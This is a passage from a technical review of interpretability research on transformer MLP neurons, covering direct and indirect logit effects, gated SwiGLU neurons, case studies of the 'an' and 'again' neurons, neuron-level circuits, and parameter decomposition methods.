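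Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short program describing where the predictions changed, and checked the program on new text. A program counted as reliable only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss. They found reliable programs for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model and 1.5% of the weights in an ordinary model with the same architecture. The figure for a sparse model from OpenAI was 15%.

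One neuron in the OpenAI model fires mainly on numbers and has only nine non-zero input weights. According to the programs, some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. This is close to what we want from a neuron's input table, though the programs only cover when each weight matters, not what it computes. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

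Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the computation that sparse training requires by starting with an ordinary trained model. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which creates intermediate units with few connections. The method needed less than 1% of the data used to train a transcoder of similar accuracy, and it worked on a model with 27 billion parameters. If we apply it to the neurons' input matrix, each unit connects a few dimensions of the residual stream to a few neurons. But those dimensions have no special meaning in an ordinary model, so a short list of them may be no easier to understand than a long one.

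## Does the method work in models with more layers?

The full method works only in one-layer models, where a neuron's layer is both the first and the last. In a deeper model, the analysis of a neuron's inputs still works in the first layer and the analysis of its outputs in the last, but neither works in the layers between.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a deep model, W_U w_out still gives a neuron's direct effect on the logits, but the neuron also has an indirect effect through the later heads and neurons that read its output. For a small change in the activation of a neuron in layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the total effect on the logits at its own position is roughly

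W_U (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_(ℓ+1)) w_out

Here J_m is the matrix of slopes for how the output of layer m responds to a small change in its input. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every set of later layers that the effect can pass through. For a neuron in the first of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, there are 2,048 terms, and only one of them is the direct effect. The slopes change with the text, so we can't compute the other terms from the weights alone.

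Suppose neuron A directly adds 1 to the logit of "bay", and a later neuron B is already active. The virtual weight from A to B is w_in,B · w_out,A = 0.5, and B lowers the logit of "bay" by 0.8 per unit of activation. A then raises B's activation by 0.5, which lowers the logit by 0.4, so A's total effect is 0.6. On a text where B is far below its threshold, A's total effect is 1.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how common indirect effects are. They trained three copies of a GELU model with 405 million parameters and examined every neuron on text that made it fire. Only about one neuron in twelve had a clear direct effect on the logits, defined as more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest. Five in six of these neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten of all neurons fell short of the cutoff and acted mainly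 through neurons in later layers. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and many small effects can add up, but a list of direct logit effects would leave out the main part of what most neurons in this model do.

Later components may also remove what earlier ones wrote. Janiak and colleagues found such clean-up in the four-layer model GELU-4L, where the direct effect of some heads is misleading because later heads consistently cancel it.

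The same opposition complicates ablation. When researchers remove a component, later ones often appear to compensate. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components were already opposing the earlier one, as B opposes A, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

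The researchers then moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They measured the responses of 81 later neurons and other directions, all chosen because their logit effects involved words for truth or falsehood. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion to the change in the main neurons, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. That ratio may not hold for neurons chosen another way.

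These responses tended to be stronger when a later direction's input weights better matched the main neuron's output direction (rank correlation 0.73), but the match didn't show whether a response would help or oppose. So some of what we can read from the weights of a one-layer model carries over to connections between neurons in a deep one.

However, such connections can be spread across many neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect them to five induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. Ranking by weights therefore found the right group of neurons, but no small part of that group was essential.

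### The input side

A neuron in a later layer also reads the outputs of earlier neurons, which adds a new sum to its pre-activation:

z = b + (terms from embeddings and heads) + Σ_k a_k · (w_in · w_out,k)

The sum runs over all neurons k in earlier layers at the same position. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, that is 33,792 neurons, and the heads also bring in the outputs of neurons at other positions. The virtual weights w_in · w_out,k are fixed, but each activation a_k has already passed through its own activation function. To predict a_k, we would first have to explain neuron k and the neurons that feed it. The token tables cover only what reaches the neuron without passing through another neuron.

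This is why Gibson had to limit the analysis of topic and style neurons to the first layer. Work on output directions has concentrated on the last layers. Even the final layer has exceptions, such as entropy neurons, which act through the final normalisation scale.

### A neuron that predicts "an"

In 2023, two researchers at a 48-hour hackathon found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that shows how much the two sides can differ. They were studying how the model chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word it hasn't produced yet. They wrote a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

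They then ran the lemon prompt again and restored one activation at a time to its value from the apple prompt, a technique called activation patching. Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Restoring the whole MLP in that layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the layer did not help overall.

The output weights were consistent with this result. The neuron's output direction had a larger dot product with the unembedding of "an" than with that of any other token, and no other neuron in the model matched "an" as well. Variants such as "An" also scored high. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was more often the model's top prediction when the neuron was more active, and it was always the top prediction at the highest activations. The model's top prediction was "an" only about 1,500 times, though the word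 occurred 12,000 times.

A neuron that matches one token may also predict others. A second neuron that matched "though" also predicted "however", so its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model would predict "though".

The researchers made much less progress on the input side. They compared the residual stream with the neuron's input weights after each layer and found that the two began to line up around layer 16. No single layer stood out as the cause, which was partly why they stopped investigating. They also found that the input weights match "an", though less closely than the output weights do. The neuron may therefore strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have begun to form. That would not explain how those layers predict that a word starting with a vowel is coming.

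### Gated neurons

Most current language models use neurons with two input directions. In a common type, SwiGLU, the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x), where Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

Here x is the residual stream after normalisation. Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU and never falls below about −0.28. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish.

Even in a one-layer model, a gated neuron would be harder to interpret. It would need two sets of token tables whose totals are multiplied, so the effect of a token in one set depends on all the tokens in the other. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of either one can't be interpreted on its own.

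Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions w_in and w_out of gated neurons in 12 models. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the two point the same way, because it adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write in a direction similar to one they read from (absolute cosine similarity above 0.5), and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. Most of these are conditional enrichment neurons, whose gate direction is roughly perpendicular to both their other read direction and their write direction. For example, such a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model also predicts a noun.

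The gate and input directions can be perpendicular and still detect the same thing. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two input directions has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates are positive, which is a stricter test than either direction alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One neuron in OLMo-7B seems to predict "well" this way, for instance after "Oh".

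Neurons without gates seem to follow a different pattern. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, 83% of neurons had an output direction at least partly opposite to their input direction, and most of the exceptions among the strongest pairs were in the last layers. They also shuffled the output directions among the neurons partway through training. After training resumed, each output direction turned towards the one its new neuron would have had without the shuffle, while the input directions barely moved. No one yet knows why training favours opposite directions.

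### The "again" neuron

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows why these cosines can't replace looking at the activations. Its output direction closely matches the direction for the token "again", and its gate and input directions both match the opposite direction. Since the gate and input directions are similar (cosine 0.72), one would expect w_gate · x and w_in · x to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive.

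In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a tool for checking such predictions. They ran the model on 20 million tokens and recorded each neuron's strongest activations separately for each combination of signs. The table shows their results for this neuron, with an example calculation using gate values of 2 and −1 and input values of 3 and −3.

| Gate | Input | Example activation | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
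|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 5.3 | 15% together with the third row | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | −5.3 | 67.7% | Next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | −0.8 | 15% together with the first row | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | 0.8 | 17.3% | "again" is the next token or a plausible one |

The activation is negative more than two thirds of the time, contrary to what the weights suggested. In the second row, the neuron lowers the logit of "again", perhaps to keep it from competing with similar adverbs.

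The clearest pattern is in the last row. When the model already tends to predict "again", for example after "once", both values are negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely. These activations reach at most 1.58, while the neuron's extremes on other text are 3.48 and −5.12, so a tool that kept only the largest activations would have missed them. They also depend on the small negative outputs of Swish. These are never larger than about 0.28 in size, so the input value has to be below about −5.7 for the activation to reach 1.58.

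This is a single neuron, which the researchers picked partly because its logit effects were easy to read. It still shows that similar weights don't guarantee that the two input values will usually have the same sign. The residual stream occupies only some of the directions available to it, and we can't tell which from the weights.

### Circuits made of neurons

If most neurons in a deep model act through other neurons, an explanation has to cover a group of them. *Through the Looking Glass* says it is "unsettled" whether neurons are the right parts for such a group.

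Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for studying neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. For a good circuit, holding everything outside it at its mean activation should leave the model's preference for the right verb form unchanged, and holding the circuit itself at its mean should remove that preference.

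About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has about 459,000 neurons, counting each one separately at every position in the text. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because the alternative they tested was the MLP's output, not its neurons. The coordinates of that output, like those of the residual stream, have no special meaning, and circuits made of them were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. A better way of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders. It holds the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of each gate at their values on a given text, much as we did for the one-layer model. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by the slope of the logit difference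 with respect to that activation.

Choosing the neurons is only the first step towards explaining the circuit. When the researchers also selected connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve 80% of the behaviour. Scoring connections by the direct effect of one neuron on another worked better than also counting effects that pass through other neurons.

They also examined how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fit their descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions,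 adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that single neurons can have a specific role in a large model. But the 23 neurons were hand-picked, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Splitting the weights into other parts

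Researchers led by the company Goodfire start from the opposite view, that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to separate computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each part reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. For the matrix that feeds the neurons, U_c is a pattern across many neurons, so the input direction of neuron k becomes

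w_in,k ≈ Σ_c U_c,k · V_c

A polysemantic neuron could then take part in several computations, each with its own reading direction. ROTATE also splits a neuron's weights, but it looks for directions that affect only a few tokens. This method looks for parts that the model needs on only a few inputs.

To find the parts, a second network estimates how much each one matters at each position. Training rewards this network for marking as few parts as possible as important. Training also requires the model's predictions to stay about the same when any combination of the other parts is wholly or partly removed. Some of these combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible.

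The researchers applied the method to a four-layer GELU model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 parts mattered at any one position. Using only the parts with any importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. Allowing more parts didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features as they grew.

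Their most important result for neuron circuits concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers found that six parts were the fewest that could still predict "her" with all the others removed. These six carried the information that "princess" is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost", and they predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But when an optimiser chose which of the other parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this test much better needed 150 parts, and its probability still fell to 0.443.

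The six parts are therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model uses much more than these parts to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by removing everything else in one fixed way. Arora and colleagues do this when they hold the other neurons at their means, so their 200 neurons may also leave out much of what the model does. Their second test partly addresses this problem by showing that the remaining neurons can't produce the right verb without the circuit.

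It is hard to say how strict such a test should be. The Goodfire decomposition held up fairly well when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but the model's predictions collapsed when the optimiser had 160. The researchers don't think a correct decomposition would have to survive every such attack.
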